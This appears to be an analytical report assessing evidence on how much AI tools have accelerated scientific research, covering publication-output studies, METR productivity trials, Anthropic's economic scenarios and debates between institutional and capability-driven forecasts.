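The figures in the critics' own paper suggest a similar gain. When they flagged papers at random, the apparent gain was 0.16 on a logarithmic scale with 10% of papers flagged and 0.31 with 20%, so flagging 14.7% should give about 0.23. Their version of the AI detector gave 0.36, which is 0.13 higher, or a gain of about 14%. This assumes that their detector flagged papers at about the same rate as the original one, but the close match between the two sides' numbers is reassuring.

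The 7% estimate is probably too low, because some authors in the comparison group started using AI later and may have gained from it too. The 17% and 25% estimates may be too high, because that comparison has no control group and would include any general rise in posting between 2022 and 2024. The best evidence of a real effect is that the same designs found no gain in data from before ChatGPT.

Even this remainder may not be caused by AI, since scientists with more manuscripts to finish have more reason to try ChatGPT. Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim. Their data end in June 2024, before most scientists had heard of agents, so the effect of today's tools could be quite different.

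### Peer-reviewed papers in the social sciences

Anyone can post a preprint, so a rise in preprints might consist of work that no journal would accept. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) instead looks at peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences. The October 2026 version reports that authors who used AI for writing published 19% more than comparable authors in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. The average author published only 0.64 papers in 2022, so 72% more is about half an extra paper a year.

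The researchers counted an author as a user if twelve marker words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. They then paired each of 53,709 users with a non-user who had a similar field, career age, country language and publication record before ChatGPT.

This avoids dating adoption from a first flagged paper, but prolific authors may still be more likely to count as users. Many authors probably used none of the twelve words before 2023, so a single appearance afterwards is enough to count them as users. Suppose 30% of later abstracts contain one of the words, whoever writes them. An author with one later paper then has a 30% chance of counting as a user, and an author with four has a 76% chance. If papers arrive at random, at an average of two per author over the three years, the authors counted as users will have published 47% more papers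 on average than the others who published at least one.

The marker words also became more common each year, so a paper from 2025 was more likely to get its author classified as a user than one from 2023. This could make the gap widen over time even if AI had no effect. The team's other definitions of a user also relied on marker words, so they don't remove the problem. The direction of the result agrees with the preprint studies, but 72% is probably a large overestimate.

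### Are the papers any better?

Filimonovic and colleagues ranked journals by a citation-based score, fixed at its 2019 value, and found that AI users' average journal improved by about 1% relative to non-users'. If AI users were flooding journals with weak papers, that average should have fallen. In 2025, users' best placement of the year was 5% higher and their worst 3% lower. Publishing more papers tends to raise the best placement and lower the worst by chance. With the number of papers held constant, the best placement was still 2.8% higher, but the decline in the worst was no longer statistically significant.

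A journal's rank is only a rough guide to the quality of its papers. Editors used to use the writing as another rough guide, and Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it is still a useful one. They measured the complexity of each abstract with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on the length of sentences and words. For preprints from 2023 or later, they treated publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a sign of quality.

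Among preprints with no sign of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to get published, but among AI-assisted preprints, they were less likely. The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference. Complex writing used to suggest that an author had taken care, but a language model can now produce it for any manuscript.

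The reversal comes from comparing AI-assisted papers with one another, so it doesn't show that they are worse on average than other papers. The most complex ones may be those whose authors left the most to the model. The reversal still makes reviewing harder, at a time when there are more papers to review. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would hurt the newcomers whom language models help with their English.

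Papers that use AI as a research method score well on some measures of originality. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared about 698,000 papers that used or developed AI methods with 430,000 that did not. The papers dated from 2004 to 2024, so most came out before ChatGPT.

| Outcome | AI papers' advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Among the 10% of papers with the most unusual combinations of references | 16.1 |
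| Introduced a new phrase that later papers reused | 5.0 |
| Among the 10% most cited after three years | 8.9 |
| Among the 10% most cited after ten years | 9.6 |

The largest advantage, in novelty, is the least convincing because of how it is measured. A paper counts as novel if it cites journals that other papers rarely cite together. Papers that use AI often cite computer science, so a biology paper can look novel because of its method alone, even if its question is routine.

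The results for different kinds of AI use fit this explanation. Papers that applied an existing AI tool had the largest advantage in unusual references (19.1 points) but an advantage of only 2.3 points in new phrases. Papers that adapted a model to their own problem had a smaller advantage in unusual references (12.0 points) and a larger one in new phrases (10.2 points). New phrases are somewhat better evidence of new ideas than unusual references are, though some may just be names for new models. Citations are also a biased measure, since AI is a fashionable subject.

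### Careers and the range of topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, suggests that AI benefits individual scientists but narrows science's overall focus. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

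To find the papers that used AI, they trained the language model BERT in two stages. They started with papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences, then added papers from other publications in which the first version had found mostly AI work. The trained model identified 310,957 AI-supported papers, or 0.75% of the total. On a test set labelled by experts, it scored 0.875, where 1 means it found every AI paper and flagged no others. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are much older than ChatGPT. The findings are therefore mainly about specialised models and older statistical tools.

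Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for the others. *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025), a submission to two US senators, cited an earlier draft of the study, in which AI users published 67% more papers and became leaders four years sooner. Such large changes between drafts suggest that the size of the advantage depends heavily on how the researchers measure it.

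Prolific scientists also have more chances to be counted as AI users. For the career analysis, Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had ever published an AI-supported paper as an AI user. If they also used this rule to compare output, it could explain part of the threefold difference. For example, if nine scientists publish one paper each in a year and a tenth publishes eleven, the group's average is two. If one of the 20 papers, chosen at random, uses AI, its author has published 6.5 papers on average, more than three times the group's average. The advantage remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, so the counting rule is unlikely to explain all of it.

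To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a language model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They then compared how widely samples of AI-supported papers and samples of other papers were spread. The spread of the AI-supported samples was 4.63% smaller. Papers that cited the same AI-supported paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that more people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. The clearest reason for the narrowing was that scientists used AI most on topics that already had plenty of data.

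This is good evidence that AI-supported research is narrower than other research, but not that AI has narrowed science as a whole. Less than 1% of the papers used AI, so the rest could have stayed as varied as before. Papers that rely on any one method, such as electron microscopy, might also cover a narrower range of topics than a sample from the whole field.

Scientists seem to have broadened their work since language models became common. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022. The 2025 share was about 23% higher than expected from the earlier trend. Papers in the major fields also became less concentrated in a few topics.

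Authors whose papers showed more signs of AI writing already worked in more fields than others before 2023, and the gap widened afterwards. This could mean that language models help people understand unfamiliar literature, or that scientists who explore more fields are also more willing to try new tools, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. In the preprint study, Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors cited more books and more recent, less-cited work after adopting a language model, though this finding relies on the same method of dating adoption as their analysis of output.

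These results don't necessarily conflict with the *Nature* study, because they concern a different technology. Specialised models need large datasets, which draws scientists towards topics that have them. A language model can explain an unfamiliar method to a biologist regardless of what data she has.

### Has the scientific literature changed course?

If AI had transformed research by 2025, some of the change might be visible in the papers themselves. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They tracked vocabulary, topics, structure, team size and number of papers. For each measure, they fitted a line that could bend in 2022:

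y = a + b × (year − 2015) + c × max(0, year − 2022).

Here b is the yearly change up to 2022, and c is how much that change sped up or slowed down afterwards. If c is close to zero, the old trend continued.

Most earlier trends in the language and topics of papers continued. The variety of words within papers showed no significant break in any field. Scientific terms continued to become denser, which one would not expect if authors were padding their papers with empty AI prose. The range of topics in computer science kept shrinking, though slightly more slowly after 2022. Much of the apparent sudden convergence of topics in the health and life sciences came from standard statements about licences and author contributions that journals had added to papers.

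However, 15 of the 45 tests on language, topics and structure, which covered nine measures in five fields, showed a significant break. Chance would rarely produce more than one or two at the strict threshold the team used. Some of these breaks were slowdowns, and some probably reflect a return to normal after the pandemic. The clearest accelerations were in the number of computer science papers.

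| Measure | Yearly change, 2015–2022 | Yearly change after 2022 | Significant break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers from Asia | +1,030 | +4,536 | Yes |
| Computer science papers from North America | +1,202 | +3,501 | Yes |
| References per health sciences paper | +0.9 | +2.6 | Yes |
| References per computer science paper | +2.1 | +0.4 | Yes |
| Different words per life sciences paper | +34 | +87 | No |
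| Life sciences papers from Asia | +1,049 | +3,182 | No |

In the last two entries, growth more than doubled in one case and tripled in the other, yet neither change passed the threshold. The study has only three yearly figures after 2022, so its tests can fail to distinguish even a large change from noise. Although Bekkerman and colleagues link the growth in computer science papers to language models, the AI boom also drew more people and money into the field, and the totals don't show how much each researcher wrote.

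### Could measures like these detect faster discovery?

If physicists had begun to make major discoveries twice as fast in 2023, the average length, vocabulary and structure of physics papers would hardly have changed. Papers reporting major discoveries would still have an introduction, a few figures and a list of references, and their share of all papers might have risen only from one in a thousand to two in a thousand.

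The measure of topics would do little better. Bekkerman and colleagues calculated it from the average difference between two randomly chosen papers. If a discovery opened a new subject that attracted 1% of all papers, only about 2% of pairs would include one of those papers. Two random papers already have little in common, so these pairs would barely raise the average.

Continuity in these measures is therefore evidence that scientists still write up and organise their research in much the same way, but it provides very little evidence about how fast they are making discoveries. Researchers could test this by applying the same measures to a known revolution, such as the acceptance of plate tectonics in the 1960s. If the measures showed no break there, there would be no reason to expect them to reveal one caused by AI.

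Citations come closer to measuring importance, but they take years to build up. Filimonovic and colleagues used journal rank instead because papers from 2025 have had little time to be cited.

### The production-progress paradox

The number of papers was a poor guide to progress long before ChatGPT. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but progress, by the available measures, has been constant or slowing. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "production-progress paradox".

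Park and colleagues found that the number of "disruptive" papers, which lead later authors to stop citing earlier work, stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew. Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. In 1970, 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize had appeared in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only 50% had. Economists have found that it takes more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of improvement in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.

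Each measure has faults. The citation measure, for example, doesn't classify AlphaFold as disruptive. Progress has clearly fallen behind the growth in papers, researchers and money, but the evidence that progress itself has slowed is weaker, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. If a much larger workforce makes breakthroughs at the same rate as before, there are fewer breakthroughs per researcher even though progress hasn't slowed.

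They argue that AI could make matters worse. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when more appear, they stick to the ones that are already famous and new ideas go unnoticed. Writing papers faster doesn't remove that limit on reading. AI also helps more with doing an analysis than with noticing that it is wrong. The two researchers had earlier collected machine learning errors affecting more than 600 papers in 30 fields.

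Another worry is that accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers once predicted the planets' motions well using a theory that put the Earth at the centre, by adding more and more circles to each orbit. In a recent experiment, an AI model trained on 10 million planetary orbits learned to predict them without learning the law of gravity.

This argument differs from their usual account of slow adoption, in which companies take up AI cautiously because a bad product loses them customers. In science, they say, adoption has far outpaced quality control. In the *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, they told the senators that more incentives to adopt AI would be pointless, because researchers who can use it productively already do. Recent surveys partly support this, since they show high rates of use, but the uneven uptake of agents suggests that some researchers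 who could benefit have not started using them.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, which hosts a copy of the essay, objected that its argument concerned language models like those of July 2025, while the AI leaders it set out to answer were predicting the effects of future systems. The objection works well against some of the essay's points, since a more capable system might find errors in code instead of adding them, or work out a law of gravity in addition to an orbit. It works less well against the point about attention, because better systems could also write more papers. They would help there only if scientists trusted them to read and judge papers too, or if hiring committees stopped rewarding the number of papers.

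### Discoveries that averages miss

By late 2026, AI systems had changed a great deal. In November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proofs establish that some quantities, such as the permanent of a matrix, can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that gives a counterexample settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

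None of the studies of output or wording could have detected these results, partly because their data end too early, but newer data would not have helped much. The collection that Bekkerman and colleagues studied averages about 25,000 mathematics papers a year, so one five-page paper would barely change the average length, vocabulary or range of topics. A survey of mathematicians would also miss it, because the argument came from a model inside Anthropic that other mathematicians weren't using.

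Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve these problems, and then three of them were solved within a few weeks. Famous successes are a biased sample, since nobody publishes a list of the problems that AI failed to solve, but three in a few weeks is still hard to explain unless AI has increased the rate of major discoveries in at least some parts of mathematics.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI, because computers can check proofs and nobody has to grow cells or recruit patients. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about biology, where promising ideas have to be tested by experiment.

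Narayanan and Kapoor would probably ask whether anyone understands the proofs. They cite the mathematician William Thurston, who proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field before they had absorbed his ideas. The same could happen in areas where AI settles the main questions. Mathematicians can at least study a five-page argument, so it is more useful to them than a computer calculation too long to read. If they build new theories from it, progress will have come from very few papers, and paper counts will be an even worse measure of progress than before.

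## How much faster would science go at a given level of use?

We can put limits on how much AI speeds up science if we know what share of research time it helps with and how much faster it makes that work. The steps AI doesn't help with soon take up most of the time, so the overall speedup is usually much smaller than the speedup on any one task it helps with. Counting papers can't settle how large the overall speedup is.

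### From faster tasks to faster research

By the estimates in Anthropic's study of Claude use, a project that needs 100 hours of research would include 27.6 hours of data analysis and 16 of writing, leaving 56.4 for everything else. If AI makes analysis and writing ten times faster, together they take 4.4 hours instead of 43.6. The whole project then takes 60.8 hours, so a scientist can do 100 / 60.8, or 1.65 times, as much research in the same time.

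In general, if a share p of the time becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Dubach (2026) applies it to software development, where writing code takes up only 25 to 35% of the work. Doubling the speed of coding therefore makes the whole job just 14 to 21% faster.

In the research example, p is 0.436 and k is 10. If analysis and writing took no time at all, the gain would rise only from 1.65 to 1 / 0.564, or 1.77. Doubling the speed of data gathering instead, which takes 28.6% of research time, would raise the gain from 1.65 to 2.15.

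These gains are for a scientist who uses AI for all her analysis and writing. Suppose that 60% of scientists do so, the rest carry on as before, and everyone was equally productive initially. Total output then rises by 39% (0.4 + 0.6 × 1.65 = 1.39). If the users had been producing 80% of the output, the increase would be 52%, so it depends on how productive the adopters already were as well as how many there are.

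Present gains appear to be smaller. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving almost 7 hours a week. If they work 45 hours a week, the same work would take about 52 hours without AI, a gain of about 16%.

### Changing tasks, queues and checking

The 65% gain holds only if the mix of tasks in a project stays the same. If analysis becomes almost effortless, an economist who used to run three versions of a regression may run fifty. The extra versions may improve her paper, but she won't finish it 1.65 times as fast.

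The 65% estimate also assumes that nothing has to wait in a queue. Suppose that scientists spend 36.6% of their working time on research and 4% on peer review, which AI doesn't help with. If the time needed to review the extra papers comes out of research, output grows by about 55% instead. If reviewers refuse to do more than they do now, the number of reviewed papers doesn't grow at all. A microscope that is already booked around the clock has the same effect, and the growing backlog of untested hypotheses in Google's survey suggests that laboratories have such queues.

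Checking AI's work to keep up its quality also takes time. If AI does an analysis in a tenth of the original time, but the scientist spends another three-tenths of that original time checking it, the analysis is only 2.5 times faster. If analysis and writing both needed this much checking, the overall gain would fall from 65% to 35%.

The estimate is too low because its time shares leave out duties other than research, which take up 63.4% of researchers' time. If AI cut the time spent on those duties by a tenth and scientists used the saved hours for research, they would have 17% more research time. Together with faster analysis and writing, that would bring the gain to 1.93.

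### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), the study behind these time shares, also includes an economic model of how much research a fixed budget could pay for. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, the researchers present the model's results as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts.

In the first scenario, AI stays as it is now, but every scientist uses it wherever it can help. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the survey of scientists had five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, which the team converted to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the human hours. The team then matched these levels to research tasks based on how feasible each task is for AI. By this estimate, AI could take over 27 to 52% of research hours, with a median of 38%.

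The team priced a researcher's time at $95 an hour and an agent's at $30, and assumed that an agent needs 0.2 hours to save a researcher one hour. Under these assumptions, $6 of agent time replaces $95 of researcher time, at about one-sixteenth of the cost.

In the second scenario, AI automates 75% of non-physical work, and in the third it automates all of it. The table shows research output as a multiple of its original level.

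| Field | Current AI, fully adopted | 75% of non-physical work automated | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | About 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | About 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

The limit of about 16 comes from the price of AI. If AI cost half as much, the limit would be about 32. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the model keeps the research budget constant, so funders would have to move money from salaries to AI. A university that kept all its staff would need a larger budget. The model also doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, which probably matters more in chemistry than in statistics.

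The arts gain the least from current AI, with a speedup of 1.35 times, because much of their work is interpretation, which AI does less well. If AI could do all of it, the arts would catch up with statistics. Without robots, chemistry would still be limited to three or four times, because chemists spend about 40% of their research time on hands-on work.

About 40% of the scientists in Anthropic's survey expected AI to be able to carry out whole research projects independently by 2030, and 64% expected this by 2035, while 16% thought it would never be able to. Most respondents were life and health scientists who already used AI, so they may be more optimistic than other scientists, but many of them also know how much laboratory work a project can involve.

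Amdahl's law gives nearly the same results as Anthropic's model for current AI. If AI does the work it takes over 16 times as fast (k = 16), the overall speedup is 1.34 when that work accounts for 27% of the hours and 1.95 when it accounts for 52%. Anthropic's results range from 1.35 for the arts to 2.02 for statistics.

The other scenarios differ more from the simple formula. If 40% of chemistry is still done by hand, the formula gives a maximum gain of 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, even if the rest takes no time. Anthropic's figure of three to four is higher, which suggests that scientists in its model can replace some hands-on work with other work. The formula also gives at most a fourfold gain for a field that automates exactly 75% of its work, but computer science gains about eightfold. The 75% may be an average over all fields, with computer science well above it.

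### Can cheap analysis replace experiments?

A chemist who used to make 100 compounds to find a useful one might have AI screen 10,000 on a computer and then make only the ten most promising. She does less laboratory work for each discovery, even though AI does none of that work. But a doctor who wants to know how many patients survive for five years can't shorten the wait with more analysis.

Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more easily scientists can use a task that has become cheap in place of one that hasn't. In a standard economic formula, the gain is

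1 / ((1 − p) + p / k^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − σ.

When σ is zero, r is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the gain approaches k^p. The table gives results for the research example and for a laboratory field in which 60% of the work becomes 16 times faster.

| σ | Analysis and writing ten times faster | Analysis and writing instantaneous | Laboratory field |
|---|---|---|---|
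| 0 | 1.65 | 1.77 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.7 | No limit | 5.3 |

If σ is below 1, the slow tasks eventually limit the gain, however fast the others become, but there is no limit if σ is 1 or above. Anthropic's figure of three to four for laboratory fields would correspond to a σ of about 0.4 to 0.7 in this formula, although Anthropic's model may work differently.

Amodei's optimism about clinical trials relies on this kind of substitution, where better drug design replaces some of the testing. If drugs need equally long trials no matter how well AI designs them, σ is close to zero for that part of medicine.

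### Do people save as much time as they think?

These calculations depend on how much time AI saves, and most estimates of that come from asking people. Even Anthropic's scenario for current AI relies partly on a survey. Experiments with programmers suggest that people can badly misjudge how much time they save.

In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39%), METR (2026) reports. But the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, Dubach notes.

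If they meant tasks took 20% less time, they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.8). The scientists in OpenAI's survey thought their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. If they overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about 1.3. A scientist who spends 7.8 hours a week on work with AI would then save about 2 hours a week instead of 7.

But scientists may not make the same mistake. The programmers in the trial knew their code very well, so AI had less to add. A biologist who rarely programs could save days on a script, and today's tools are far better than those of early 2025.

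METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the newcomers. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

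METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

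For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20 of the 100 hours. If she keeps two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving falls from 20% to 12.5%, and if she keeps out all four, it falls to zero.

Agents also make it harder to time the work, because programmers often do something else while an agent is running. And some participants said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so the times being compared were not always for equivalent work.

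METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave every participant the same task, which avoids the problem of people choosing which tasks to submit. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. Each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

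The pilot compared two AI models with each other, so it can't show how much time either saved compared with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as the tools in the 2025 trial did, participants with Fable 5 would still have worked about 1.5 times as fast as people without AI (1.8 / 1.19). This estimate applies to one task, which favoured AI because a computer can measure exactly how fast a script runs.

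### The pace of research at Anthropic

A faster programmer doesn't necessarily make a whole laboratory faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR investigation of this question at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

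That is close to the 1.96 for computer science in Anthropic's first scenario, but the match may be a coincidence. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. It also measures improvement in AI models, while the scenario measures research output in general. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

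Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more of it. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

To double the pace of progress, labour has to grow 3.5-fold if computing power stays the same, but only has to double if computing power doubles too. Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on this formula.

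新智元 reports a twelvefold rise in productivity among Anthropic employees who tried an unreleased model. If AI multiplied the whole company's research labour by twelve, Tadepalli's formula, which assumes a σ of 1, would give 3.9 times as much progress without extra computing power. With a σ of 0.5, it would be 2.7 times as much.

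## Does the pattern of uptake favour institutional accounts over capability-driven forecasts?

The pattern of uptake favours institutional accounts only slightly. Scientists use AI widely but not deeply, as institutional accounts imply, but most capability-driven forecasts also fit this pattern at this stage. The two sides differ mainly over what happens once AI can do research by itself, and surveys of people using today's tools provide little evidence about that.

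The argument that uptake favours the institutional account has four premises:

1. Scientists are taking up AI slowly.
2. The institutional account predicts slow uptake.
3. Capability-driven forecasts predict fast uptake.
4. The pace of science depends on how quickly ordinary scientists take up AI.

The first premise is true only of the depth of use. More than half of researchers had used AI for work within three years of ChatGPT's release, but it assists only about a tenth of working hours in American science jobs. The argument therefore has to start from wide but shallow use, and the next two premises have to state how strongly institutional accounts and capability-driven forecasts each predicted that pattern.

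### How strongly did each side predict shallow use?

Evidence favours a view only if that view made the evidence more likely than its rival did. Suppose that the institutional account gave wide but shallow use a probability of 0.8 and capability-driven forecasts gave it 0.6. These numbers are invented. For someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely, the probability of the institutional account becomes

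(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

So the evidence moves her from 50% to 57%, and it would move a sceptic who began at 20% to 25%. She would need eight independent pieces of evidence this strong to get from 50% to 90%, and eight surveys that all find light use of chatbots are far from independent.

The result depends heavily on the 0.6 probability of shallow use under capability-driven forecasts. If it were only 0.1, the same evidence would raise the probability of the institutional account to 89%. A figure that low would fit a 2023 prediction that AI would be doing most scientific research by 2026. It would not fit Amodei's forecast, because his 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, or the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which most of the early acceleration takes place inside one company.

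The AI 2027 team also stated its expectations in the joint article that Asterisk published in November 2025, where both camps expected gradual diffusion until "strong AGI" arrives. They added that when AI takes over one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so research will speed up but not dramatically. Judged by that article, 0.6 is too low. With 0.75, the institutional account would rise only to 52%. However, both camps wrote the article nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, when gradual diffusion was easier to predict than in 2022.

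Scientists would also make shallow use of AI if it couldn't yet do much of their work. The gaps in agent use between economists and education researchers, and between men and women in the same discipline, are better evidence for choosing between the two accounts. The institutional account predicts such gaps, while capability-driven forecasts allow for them but imply they are temporary. The gaps therefore add some support to the institutional account until someone shows how fast they close.

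### Do the keenest adopters set the pace?

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the fourth premise. The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, wrote it in reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. Their essay notes that courts and insurers still use decades-old techniques to predict risk. It also describes a newer tool for predicting sepsis, sold to hospitals by the software company Epic, that missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

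The team replied that these examples come from the most cautious adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will determine the speed. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor needed a decision from its medical director, a contract worth millions, technical work and staff training. A doctor who wants ChatGPT to look over a treatment plan needs none of this. The team cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions.

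Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a very different figure for the same profession, the roughly 12% of American doctors who had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. Each side has picked the survey that supports its view. Because the two figures are from about the same time, most of the sixfold gap must come from differences in the surveys' questions and samples.

Whether the keenest adopters set the pace of science depends on how unequal the gains from AI are. If ten out of 1,000 equally productive laboratories used AI to become 100 times as productive and the rest changed nothing, total output would roughly double, although a survey would show only 1% adoption. If half of the 1,000 used AI to become 20% more productive instead, a survey would show 50% adoption, but total output would rise by only 10%.

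Mathematics can come close to the first case, because a proof found by one group settles the question for everyone. The AI-written proofs of late 2026 didn't require most mathematicians to change how they work. In drug development, by contrast, if ten laboratories proposed 100 times as many drugs, the same hospitals would have to test them on the same supply of patients.

### Fast sign-up and deep change

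Narayanan and Kapoor respond to figures for rapid adoption by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model in a day, but those people need much longer to change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they cite "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users turned to one on any given day.

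But the same example can also support capability-driven forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-5 switched between models automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that this dramatically increased the use of thinking models. Hardly anyone had to learn anything, and no institution had to change its rules. Some of what looks like slow human adaptation is therefore poor product design, which developers can fix quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor count this fix as product development, a stage before diffusion, and a user whose question goes to a better model hasn't necessarily changed how she works. Still, anyone forecasting from the 1% figure alone would have expected a much longer delay.

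Their other answer is that results still have to pass through experiments, clinical trials and peer review. Some people who expect the fastest progress in AI accept this. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark consider a future in which AI systems build their own successors. They write that even then, more intelligence couldn't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and bottlenecks would still determine the pace of change most people feel.

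The fixed time that some research takes supports the institutional account more strongly than the surveys do. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years whether or not the researchers use agents, so a survey of how many use them can't show how much that limit constrains research.

### How do AI companies use AI?

According to the AI Futures Project, the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, their staff are skilled at using AI, and they can try new models before anyone else. Their goal is recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as using AI models to design and build more capable ones with little human intervention. Success could speed up AI research even if universities changed nothing.

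The companies report much deeper use of AI than any survey of scientists has found. The table combines figures from Anthropic with those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes the company's research organisation.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
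| Agent workdays per human workday at OpenAI | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, at the prices customers pay | "Modest" use, January 2026 | Over $600, mid-August 2026 |

Only 20% of the social scientists in Anthropic's survey used a coding agent regularly in early 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher went from modest to daily use in under eight months. This supports the claim that AI companies face few of the usual barriers to diffusion.

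Money explains part of the difference. At $600 a day, a year of 250 working days would cost $150,000, more than most American universities pay a postdoc. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but a university would have to. By November, the heaviest users at OpenAI were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026).

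An agent's workday isn't equivalent to a person's, and writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March 2026, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high. METR later estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, and attributed only part of the speedup to AI.

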